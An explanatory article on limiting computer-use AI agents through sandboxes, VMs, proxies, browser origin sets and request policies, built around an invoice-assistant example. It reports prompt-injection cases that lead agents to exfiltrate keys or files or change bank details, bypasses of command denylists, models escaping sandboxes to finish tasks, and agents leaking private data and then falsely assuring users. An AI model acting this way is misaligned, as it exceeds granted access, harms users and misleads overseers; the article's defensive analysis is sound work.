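# Sandboxed browsers, read-only starts and backups for AI agents that use computers and online accounts

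## What a computer-using agent can reach and damage

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through screenshots, clicks, typing and often a terminal, choosing its own steps towards a task. People use such agents to fill in forms, sort files and work in web-based office software. The same abilities let an agent delete a record, send a document to the wrong company or give a stranger access to an account. To limit that damage, engineers run the agent in a sandbox, which lets a program reach only listed files, processes and network addresses. They also give its account permission to view data before permission to change it, and they keep backups.

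In an invented example, an AI agent works as an office assistant at a small firm that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants. The firm keeps its books in a SaaS billing application, which people use over the web through an account and which stores its data on the provider's servers. The office manager logs in each morning and hands the work to the agent. The agent records supplier invoices that arrive by email, invoices the restaurants and sends reminders to those that pay late. About 2,000 customer invoices are open at any time, worth $400 each on average.

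### The loop and the places it runs

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the model may request, such as taking a screenshot or running a command. Anthropic's developer page *Computer use tool* describes the loop for its Claude models. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of 17 permitted operations. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at given screen coordinates. The program performs the click, because the model has no connection to the machine, and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot. The model then requests the next step. The loop ends when a reply contains no request or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

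The invoice assistant might open the list of overdue accounts in one pass and the first restaurant's record in the next, but a single pass can also include many actions. Anthropic lets Claude request several actions in one reply, and one batch can complete a whole multistep operation. It therefore warns developers who want a person to confirm important steps to check before each action. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write scripts to drive the browser, and a script can contain a loop, so one pass may send one reminder or two hundred. The model may also misjudge what it has done. Anthropic says Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without looking at the result.

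Clicking through screens is slow, so agents do it mainly when they have no better way to use the software. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that much useful work sits in dashboards and admin panels with no public API, the interface through which programs exchange data directly. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes how its office agent, Claude Cowork, first tries a ready-made connection to the service, then a browser, and only then the screen.

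A computer-using agent may control the user's own desktop. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced this kind of control by March 24, 2026 and had brought it to its Windows app by April 3. Anthropic says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude asks before it uses each application, and Anthropic blocks some, such as trading platforms, by default. But the screenshots capture whatever is visible, and clicking a link in an email program can open a browser that the user never approved. OpenAI's Codex agent also asks permission for each application, and it can work with the clipboard as well as application windows.

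A second possibility is to run the agent in a virtual machine (VM) on that desktop. A VM is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. Often, only part of an agent said to run "in a VM" actually does. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a design in which commands and code run inside the VM, while the agent's loop runs directly on the computer, as does reading and writing in the folders the user has connected.

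The agent can also work on a remote machine. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork now runs its tasks on Anthropic's servers and uses an app on the user's computer to reach local files or the user's browser. Developers can rent remote desktops from other companies. In the Daytona example, the agent's loop runs in the developer's own notebook, and its clicks happen on the rented desktop.

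Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, find none of these places satisfactory. A cloud workspace spares the user's PC but requires the user to move data and applications there. A separate computer contains the damage, but it costs money, is inconvenient and lacks the user's real working state. The everyday PC has all the context but also carries all the risk. They also measured how much of that PC a task needs. On OSWorld, a collection of test tasks in ordinary applications, the unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. Agents and people doing the tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. An agent's access to the machine could therefore be cut substantially without hindering its work. These counts don't include what the agent can reach through open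 browser tabs.

### What a login hands over

When the office manager logs in to the billing application, the provider's server sends the browser a short string called a session identifier, which the browser stores in a cookie, a small piece of data. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2023), a draft of the internet standard, explains that the browser returns the string with each later request to that site and that the server can use it to connect the requests, so the manager types the password only once. Programs that connect without a browser commonly use a token, another string that stands in for the login.

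An agent that works in this browser sends the same cookie. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, points out that the web application therefore receives each of the agent's requests as the user's own. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning the power an agent has merely because it acts in a session where the user has already logged in. The manager asked only for reminders to late payers. But the manager is an administrator of the billing account, so the session also allows the agent to delete customers, invite new users and replace the bank account printed on every invoice, although nobody decided to give it those powers.

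The session also connects websites that browsers keep apart. A browser identifies a website by its origin, the combination of protocol, host and port, and stops a script on one origin from reading pages on another. An agent reads a page on one site and acts on the next, so, as Hossen observes, it becomes a channel between them. *AgentTell* (2026) measured leaks through that channel with no attacker present. In one task, agents learned from one website that the user held a post in an organisation, a fact the user had asked them to keep private. They later registered the user for an event on a different site. Agents that had read about the affiliation revealed it by picking the matching registration route in 90.3% of sessions. About a third of the sessions with leaks ended with the agent assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing.

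A sandbox around the computer does little to protect data in online accounts, because that data is stored elsewhere. Suppose the invoice assistant runs in a VM and deletes a restaurant's record by mistake. The browser in the VM sends the request, but the provider's server removes the record, so the record will still be gone if the manager replaces the VM with a clean one. Anthropic tells Cowork users that isolation protects the computer but "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted". It advises developers to use a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges and, separately, to withhold account logins where possible. Only the first precaution is workable for the invoice assistant, because it needs a login to reach the invoices.

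### How it goes wrong, and how badly

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts failures by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

A user can ask for something harmful deliberately or carelessly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a deliberate case in which an insider tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both, and the evidence disappears. In the billing office, a careless manager might tell the agent to "clear out the old drafts", forgetting that forty of them await a colleague's signature.

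The model can also cause harm on its own, for example by confusing two restaurants with similar names and canceling the wrong one's debt. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an earlier browser agent, lists mistakes that are hard to reverse as a risk. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic does not conclude that they must be less dangerous, because they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

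Outside attackers typically use prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A PDF from a supposed supplier might say that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account number must be entered in the billing application before anyone processes the invoice. A filter cannot simply remove all instructions, because agents need some of the ones they come across. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that sets out to summarise one entry in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on another entry, and sensibly summarises both. They argue that an attack differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from.

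Computer scientists call the underlying problem the confused deputy. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let its callers name the output file. When a caller named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler got its authority from one party and its target from another, and nothing checked whether the authority was meant for that target. With the invoice assistant, the authority comes from the manager's session and the target, a bank account, comes from the supplier's PDF.

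Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage a failure could do given what the agent can reach. In the simplest form, expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an invoice assistant fails badly in one run out of 1,000, and a bad failure ruins every invoice within reach. If it can reach all 2,000 open invoices, $800,000 is at stake and the expected loss is $800 per run. Halving the failure rate reduces that to $400. Limiting each run to 20 invoices instead reduces it to $8. Expected loss also understates the danger of exposing every invoice, since a small firm might not survive losing $800,000 once.

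The probability of a successful attack is also hard to estimate, because attackers can try again. On a benchmark of prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5 to 6%. The size of the loss is easier to control, at least if someone decides in advance what the agent may reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out an assistant that can redirect a company's payments.

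### Four kinds of action

*Uploading* sends data out. Suppose the assistant means to attach an invoice to a message to a restaurant, but instead attaches the price list, which includes every customer's private discount. The restaurant now has a copy, and a backup can't undo the disclosure. Data can also leave without a file being attached. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmission, and also visiting a web address that contains it.

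*Downloading* can bring harmful software onto the machine. An assistant may read in an email that the attached invoice needs a special viewer, then download the viewer and run it. Such a program damages the machine first, and a sandbox helps limit that damage. Under OpenAI's guidance, an agent should get the user's confirmation immediately before running newly downloaded software.

*Changing settings* can affect what happens long after the change. If the assistant replaces the firm's bank account number, every later invoice directs the customer's money to the wrong place, including invoices that a person writes by hand. Granting access also has lasting effects. Hossen notes that an outside program's permission to use an account continues after the agent's session ends. OpenAI always requires confirmation at the time of the action for changes to permissions, sharing and access keys, and it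 requires the user to take over for the final step of changing a password.

*Running for a long time* lets an agent repeat a small error many times. Suppose an assistant reads 3/12 as 12 March when the billing application means 3 December, and overnight it sends late-fee notices to 600 restaurants that owe nothing yet. OpenAI's guidance calls for the user's confirmation immediately before an agent sends anything to a third party, but it also lets the agent group several well-defined actions into one request. A manager who approves all 600 notices at once may not notice the date. An agent can also work while nobody is watching. Cowork keeps working after the user closes the laptop, and it runs scheduled tasks with no device online. OpenAI advises developers to limit steps, time or cost, and to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's closing message.

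Engineers disagree about where to put the main limit on such an assistant. Some would put it around the machine, using a sandbox or VM to confine files, programs and network traffic. Others would put it in the browser session, through which requests to the billing application pass, or in the account's permissions, so that the assistant logs in as a user who cannot change bank details. Some would rely instead on a person or a second model to approve each risky action. Others accept that some mistakes will get through and focus on restoring what was lost.

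## Limits on the machine's files, terminal and network

The main argument for starting with the machine is that an operating system can block an action regardless of why the agent attempted it. A misleading document or a careless request can change what a model does, but a rule that blocks a program from opening a folder works the same way whatever text the model was given. Anthropic made this argument in a May 2026 account of how it secures its own agents, using the example of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts). If credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the problem started with a user, a model or an attacker.

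In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of it read like routine setup instructions, but one step had Claude read a file of cloud-service keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the prompt was repeated 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times. Anthropic's defences inside the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. The company concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a file rule that blocks access to the keys, and an egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a program may send data to. Repeating a single prompt is weak evidence of how often phishing succeeds in general, but it does rule out bad luck in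 this case.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues that even a perfectly well-behaved model can do something dangerous if nothing around it limits what it can do. It also argues that an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action.

A firm boundary also reduces interruptions. Claude Code at first let the agent read freely but asked the user to approve every file change, command and network connection. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work largely without asking, and requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure damage, but people will probably read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them.

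### Three kinds of sandbox

The common designs all depend on a kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. The designs differ in which kernel handles these requests and how much else runs on it.

An operating-system sandbox uses the computer's kernel to enforce rules attached to a program when it starts. macOS includes one called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap can start a program with a private view of the file system that shows only chosen folders. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program without administrator rights give up its access to files and network ports. Any program that a sandboxed program launches inherits the same rules, so a script cannot escape them by starting another script.

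*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool of the same name that combines several of these parts. Sandlock creates a new process and holds it until the restrictions are in place, then starts the agent's command. It uses Landlock to give the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders the process may read and which it may write to. It also installs a filter called seccomp, which blocks some dangerous system calls and passes a few others to a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor makes decisions that fixed rules cannot cover in advance, such as whether a connection leads to a permitted host. It can also tighten the rules partway through a job. For example, if an agent needs the network to install software but not to test it, the supervisor can withdraw network access when the tests begin.

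A big advantage of this design is speed. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay at the start of each one adds up. Wang and Zheng report start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock and 30 for bubblewrap, compared with about 100 for Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers run without administrator rights. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the coding agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026.

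An operating-system sandbox blocks only what its rules forbid, and programs inside it still call the computer's real kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from what Sandlock protects against, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from different customers on shared hardware. Some software does not work under the restrictions, and users have to run it outside the sandbox.

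A container gives a program its own files, processes and network settings, but it shares the host's kernel (Sekaran and Selajev, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*). Google's gVisor reduces the host kernel's exposure by adding a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls. This slows some work and breaks some build tools. Anthropic uses gVisor when its chat product, claude.ai, runs code. The container sits on Anthropic's servers and its files last for one session, so the code cannot reach anything on the user's computer. That would make this design awkward for an agent that has to file things in the user's folders. Anthropic mainly needs to protect its own infrastructure here, and to protect its customers from one another.

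A full VM has its own kernel. Anthropic chose this for Cowork because it did not expect office staff to judge terminal commands. In the design it described in May 2026, the only parts of the computer's disk visible inside the VM were the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host operating system's password store (the keychain), and the VM received a token for that session with reduced powers, which Anthropic could revoke separately. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operated outside the VM's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the VM.

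A compromised agent could still ruin everything in the selected folder. It might also read files outside the folder through a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location. This can happen if the software checks the link's own address and only then follows it. Cowork therefore follows the link first and then checks where it leads.

### A restricted terminal

A single terminal command can delete a folder or send it to a server abroad. Claude Code's sandbox was built for the terminal.

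Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Claude Code manual, gives the default rules as of May 2026. Commands may read most of the computer's files but write only in the working folder and its subfolders. They have no direct access to the network. All traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to approved domains. A request for a new domain prompts the user for approval.

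These rules cover commands and the programs they start. They do not cover clicking, which happens on the user's actual desktop, so the sandbox restricts little beyond the terminal if a company also lets the agent work through the screen.

File and network limits also depend on each other. If the invoice assistant can write only in its own folder but can connect anywhere, it can read the firm's saved passwords and send them to a stranger. If the network is closed but the assistant can write to any file, it could alter a startup file that an unrestricted program reads the next morning, and that program would make the connection. Anthropic warns against both cases. Its own default leaves most files readable, so the network rule is the main protection in a case like the phishing exercise, unless the user also blocks access to the folder that holds the keys.

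Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer than guarding them inside it. Docker's *Default security posture* describes this setup for agents in small VMs. The agent sends requests to an outside service without the key, and a proxy on the host adds the key before forwarding them. The agent cannot read the key, so it cannot paste it into an email, but it can still misuse the service as long as the proxy keeps adding the key to its requests.

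Many users try to restrict the terminal by listing commands instead. A denylist names forbidden commands. Rashidi reports that a research tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists published on the code-sharing site GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. An allow list, which permits only the commands it names, is stricter, but permitted commands can still do damage. The command "find" is mostly used to search for files, but with the right options it deletes them, and a permitted programming language can do almost anything. Wang and Zheng add that a hostile program can rename a forbidden tool or rebuild its functions, so Sandlock treats command names only as a signal for tightening other rules. Limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach apply regardless of its name or what it tries to do.

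Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different limits. The aim is to avoid giving one agent all three parts of what Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In the billing office, one stage could open a supplier's PDF with no network access and pass on the supplier's name, the amount and the date. A second stage, with network access, would enter those details without opening the PDF. Wang and Zheng caution that a hijacked first stage cannot send data out but can still pass on false values. The second stage would then enter a wrong amount in the books.

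### What an approved domain allows

Another of Anthropic's cases shows how a network rule can work as designed and still let files out. Cowork had to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list of approved domains. An outside researcher reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's file service. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the files through to the attacker's account.

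Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the VM, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks certain request headers that could have made the server fetch material on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic placed the check in the VM because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

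The company learned that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable there. The invoice assistant has the same problem. If the billing provider's address is on the list, an attacker could open an account there and put that account's key in a PDF. Data sent to the attacker's account would then go to an approved address. A proxy that accepts only the firm's token would stop this, but it would not prevent misuse of the firm's account.

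Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the domain name that the program supplies, and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out, and that a program may be able to name one host while reaching another. Sandlock can apply finer rules, restricting requests by host, path (the part of a web address after the host name) and method (such as fetching a page or submitting data). To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, it has to decrypt the connection, and the sandboxed program must trust a certificate that the sandbox supplies. In one test, Wang and Zheng found that checking individual messages added about 35 microseconds per exchange, which hardly matters to an agent waiting seconds for a model's reply.

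### What isolation costs and where it fails

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine (VM) can also hide its activity from the company's security software. Large firms install programs that watch each computer for suspicious activity, but Cowork's VM appears to them as a single process whose contents they can't inspect. If the invoice assistant ran a malicious file viewer inside the VM, the firm's monitoring might show nothing unusual. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

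VMs also break down. Cowork originally ran the whole agent, including its loop, inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside. One advantage of the original arrangement was that no component outside the VM could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a component, and an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without the sandbox. Anthropic considers the loss of this advantage in Cowork small, because the VM still controls which files and network connections are available to any code the agent runs.

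It also moved some connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, out of the VM and onto the user's computer. The connectors had been hard to audit inside the VM and tended to break when it updated. Administrators now have to decide which connectors to trust, as they would with any program a user installs.

When its sandbox was unavailable, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands unprotected, though a setting could make it stop instead. Sandlock refuses to run on Linux versions too old to enforce its rules. Stopping seems the better choice for an agent that works overnight, when an on-screen warning is of little use.

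In Anthropic's account, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp were dependable, and most of the weaknesses were in newer code around the sandbox, including the company's own proxy, which failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read the project's settings until the user had agreed. Sandboxes can also fail outright. Rashidi's survey includes a test in which capable models broke out of containers that researchers had deliberately weakened.

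Some models are also less likely than others to break out. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. This improvement in the model's behavior doesn't show how often a sound sandbox holds. A firm with no sandbox or other boundary would depend on that behavior alone.

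Independent comparisons of the tools are scarce. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes by telling agents to escape from a project that contained fake keys and user data. None blocked everything. Claude Code's sandbox stopped writes outside the folder, but the agent read the file of keys and sent it to an outside host. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the sandbox denies network access by default, possibly because TNG ran every tool in a mode that skipped approval prompts. In TNG's own container, an agent with full rights deleted the container's file system but did not affect the host. TNG's other tool blocked attempts to read the keys and to reach files outside the folder. TNG's advice that an imperfect sandbox is better than none is hard to dispute, but its ranking deserves some caution because it built two of the four products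 it tested.

Less evidence supports the larger claim that the machine is the best place for the main limit. Rashidi found that none of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control tested its method against the other kind on a shared benchmark. Sandlock passed all ten of its own checks, but these tested whether its rules worked, such as whether it refused a forbidden read. Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account, complained that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. His own answer is to use a sandbox that is separate from the agent's maker. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes, all using the same protocols, that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox restricted to chosen folders and hosts.

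### A sandbox for the invoice assistant

The billing office could start from Docker's defaults, which block outgoing connections and keep the host's files out of the VM unless someone shares a folder. The assistant needs a browser for the billing application, access to the firm's email and somewhere to put the day's invoices. One reasonable configuration would be this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
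| Machine | A VM with its own browser, which the office replaces with a clean one each morning |
| Input files | One folder with copies of the day's supplier invoices, which the assistant can read but not change |
| Output files | One empty folder for finished documents |
| Terminal | Writes outside the VM only to the output folder |
| Network | Everything blocked except the billing application and the mail service |
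| Credentials | Saved passwords and keys stay on the host, and a proxy adds a key where a service accepts one |
| Failure | If the VM or the proxy does not start, the task stops |

The daily replacement matters because, in Docker's design, whatever the agent installs stays in the VM until someone removes it. The network list will probably grow during the first week because web applications often load scripts or payment forms from other domains. Each added domain also makes its functions available to the agent.

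Suppose a supplier's email contains instructions to download a special viewer. The assistant tries, but the download fails because the site is not on the allowlist. If the viewer comes as an attachment, the assistant can run it, but only in a VM that holds copies of the day's invoices and cannot reach the office manager's documents. The office deletes the VM and loses perhaps a few hours' work.

The price list sits in another folder, so the folder rule keeps the assistant from attaching it to a message by mistake. The rule does not cover the billing application, though, where some pages may also show the customers' discounts. The assistant can read those pages and could include the discounts in an email.

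Browser logins are harder to protect than keys. A proxy can add a key when one program connects to another, but when a person logs in through the VM's browser, the session cookie stays there. Any program that takes control of the VM may be able to use that cookie. The office can reduce this risk by not logging in to other accounts in that browser.

If the assistant then reads a PDF with false bank details and enters them in the billing application, the VM's network limit lets the change through. The destination is on the list of allowed sites, and the cookie is valid. A rule on paths could block requests to the bank-details page, but only if that page has its own address and someone in the office knows it.

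## Limits inside the browser session

A secure VM with a strict network rule doesn't prevent harm on a permitted site. The assistant could still replace the firm's bank account details or delete the office manager's whole mailbox through a logged-in tab.

The argument for enforcing the limit in the browser is that clicks in a web application take effect through it, and software there can inspect a request before encryption, along with the page and tab it came from. Berschadski (2026) adds in *Future Mode Part 2* that the browser already has the employee's work identity, open documents and company access rules. Berschadski manages Google's business version of Chrome and so has a product to sell, but one example in the post closely resembles the billing office. In it, an agent logs in to several billing platforms, collects PDF invoices and reconciles them.

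Limits inside the browser also need restrictions on the machine itself, because an agent that controls the whole desktop could switch off a protective extension or open another browser that doesn't have it.

### Choosing a browser for the agent

Before writing any rules, an office can limit an agent by giving it a browser profile logged in to fewer accounts. A profile stores cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions, and one computer can hold several.

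| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could reach | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | Every account the user is logged in to, and possibly those with saved passwords | Almost none |
| Separate profile | Only the accounts that someone has logged in to for the agent | Tasks that need any other account |
| Remote disposable browser | Any account that someone logs in to there, but no files on the user's computer | Tasks that need local files or the office network, unless someone arranges access |
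| Logged-out browser | Public pages, and whatever the user wrote in the task | Everything behind a login |

Google's assistant Gemini Spark uses the user's everyday browser profile and requires no setup. Sood (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that, with the user's permission, Spark uses signed-in accounts and saved credentials, for example to write to landlords about apartments the user has bookmarked.

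An agent can end up using accounts that have nothing to do with its task. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) recounts an attack on OpenAI's Operator in which a user asked the agent to look into a bug report on GitHub. The report, which anyone could have posted, contained instructions to fetch the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was also logged in, and send it to an attacker's site. If the agent had been using a separate browser profile with no Hacker News login, it would have found no private address there.

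The VM in the billing office already has its own browser, so the agent doesn't need a separate profile there. On the manager's ordinary computer, a second profile would separate the cookies but not the files, so a program that the agent downloaded and ran could still read the manager's documents. If the manager logs in to the billing application by single sign-on with a Google or Microsoft account, the agent's profile may also get a session for that whole account, including its email and stored documents.

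Google's *Computer Use* describes a remote browser that Google was offering to developers as a preview. Google runs the browser in a container, and the developer's program controls it either by sending simple commands, such as a click at given coordinates, or by connecting a standard automation tool. A person can watch the browser on live video. Deleting the container also deletes any malicious software the agent has picked up. But the invoice assistant would have to log in to the billing application from this browser, so the session cookie would be on another company's machine for as long as the browser ran.

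A hijacked agent has the least access when it browses while logged out, although it can still fill in public forms and reveal what the user told it. A logged-out agent is useless for recording invoices, but when a PDF gives new bank details for a supplier, it could look up the supplier's published phone number so that the manager can call and check. TechRepublic's *Google Touts ‘Biggest Upgrade to Chrome in Its History’ With Gemini AI* reports that Gemini in Chrome did not work in Chrome's private mode at launch, but a fresh profile with no logins is a reasonable substitute.

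### Chrome's origin sets

Separating logins doesn't help when one task needs several accounts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes Google's solution, which lets the agent use the everyday browser but restricts which websites it can access during each task. Parker was concerned that an agent moving freely between websites undoes the separation between origins that browsers enforce on scripts.

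The planning model chooses the agent's steps and proposes the origins it needs. A gating function then decides which of those origins are relevant to the task. Google keeps web content away from this function so that a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Chrome keeps two sets of approved origins for the session. The model can receive content from read-only origins, and the agent can also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds all other origins' content from the model, even when it is embedded in an approved page, as advertisements often are.

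Suppose the office manager is logged in to ten sites. An unrestricted agent can carry data from any of them to any other, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 routes. To record a supplier's invoice, the assistant needs to read the mail site and the supplier's site and type in the billing application. With two read-only origins and one read-writable origin, only two routes remain, both into the billing application.

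The sets can grow during a task. If the planner requests an origin outside the readable set, a second model that sees no unfiltered web content checks whether the visit fits the task, before Chrome adds the origin and opens the page. The same check applies when a page itself starts navigation to a new origin.

Chrome also checks addresses written by the model, because opening an address can itself leak data. An attacker might hide text in an email that instructs the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site with a restaurant's private discount at the end of the address. The attacker's server would record the full address even if the page didn't exist. Chrome therefore restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones. This fixed rule doesn't depend on a model recognising the trick.

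Origin sets don't restrict what the agent does on an approved site. If the billing application is read-writable, the assistant can change the bank account there. They also wouldn't necessarily prevent the leaks from one site to another that *AgentTell* measured. Both sites were part of the task, so a gating function would probably approve both.

A stricter rule would keep each task on a single origin. At a W3C (2025) meeting on standards for agents in browsers, a participant noted that ruling out actions across origins makes the trust model easier. The rule would also stop the assistant from copying an invoice from the email into the billing application, which is most of its job.

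Parker wrote that the first version Google released tracked only the read-writable set, because the team needed to see how the limits affected real tasks. Parker doesn't explain how that version treats a site the agent only needs to read. If Chrome adds such a site to the read-writable set, the agent can also type there, and the three sites in the invoice example have six routes between them instead of two.

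Since then, Google has expanded the agent much more than it has documented the limit. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) covered the January 28 launch of "auto browse", which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. Spark gained its connection to Chrome in July. In August, Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

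In an undated version of its source code settings for agents, Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, has origin gating on by default and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive sites. The option to confirm a move to any new origin is off by default. According to comments in the code, that option can work by asking the user or a server, and a trial mode records the server's answer without acting on it. Another option hides frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, which is the kind of filter a read-only set needs, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is off by default. Google can change such options for particular groups of users, so the defaults do not establish what any one person's browser does. They also provide no evidence that the full two-set design had reached everyone.

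Chrome's origin sets also apply only to Google's own agent. Many other agents control the browser through automation protocols designed for software testing, where the browser can safely trust the program sending commands. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that Google engineers have proposed a "restricted session" for one of these protocols, WebDriver BiDi. An agent would start with only default permissions and have to ask for any others. An access list would specify which websites it may visit, which commands it may send and which browser events it may receive, either for the whole session or for particular tabs. The browser could mark the tabs an agent controls and let the user withdraw a permission, pause the session or stop the agent.

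Under the proposal, permission to click on a page covers every button the agent can activate there, and the browser cannot by itself distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data. This problem was still unsolved in November 2026, when the proposal was at an early stage.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE, a Chrome extension built by Meng and colleagues, restricts agents without relying on which buttons they click. A rule that permits a click at one point on the screen and forbids it at another is unreliable, because what lies under that point depends on the website, the state of the page and the size of the screen. Forbidding a destination is not much more reliable. When the researchers blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. There are too many routes to the same page for anyone to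 list and block them all.

Whichever route the agent takes, the browser reads or changes the user's data on a website by sending an HTTP request, a message with a method and an address. The method GET usually fetches something and POST usually submits something. On GitLab, a site where programmers store code, a POST request to the address for SSH keys adds a key that lets its holder into the user's account. CELLMATE checks requests because their effect doesn't depend on how the agent came to send them.

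The extension needs a list of what each request does. Meng and colleagues propose that website owners publish one, called an *agent sitemap*, that matches requests to named actions. In their example for Amazon, a GET request for the cart page is "ViewCart", a POST request to the cart is "UpdateCart", and a POST request to the final checkout address is "PlaceOrder". They wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions, starting from an internal table in GitLab's software that connects each address to the code that handles it.

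Policies then refer to the named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. The website's owner, a company's administrator or a trusted outside group writes the policies in advance, and CELLMATE picks from them for each task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and names the websites it requires. If the request doesn't make this clear, as in "purchase a coffee maker", the agent gets no access.
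2. For each website, the model sees the request and the descriptions of the available policies. It chooses the smallest set that would complete the task and fills in values such as a price limit.
3. The user sees the chosen policies in a dialog, where they can change them before agreeing.
4. The extension compares every request from the agent's browser session with those policies. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them, and CELLMATE refuses actions on unrelated websites.

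The model makes its choice before the agent opens any page, so text on a malicious page cannot influence it. CELLMATE also requires policy authors to order the policies on each website so that, when two cover the same action, one permits strictly less than the other. Without this order, "the smallest set" would not be well defined.

With a sitemap for the billing application, the manager's request to send reminders might give the assistant permission only to view overdue invoices and send reminders. Instructions in a PDF could still lead the assistant to open the bank-details page and type a new number, but CELLMATE would block the request that saves it.

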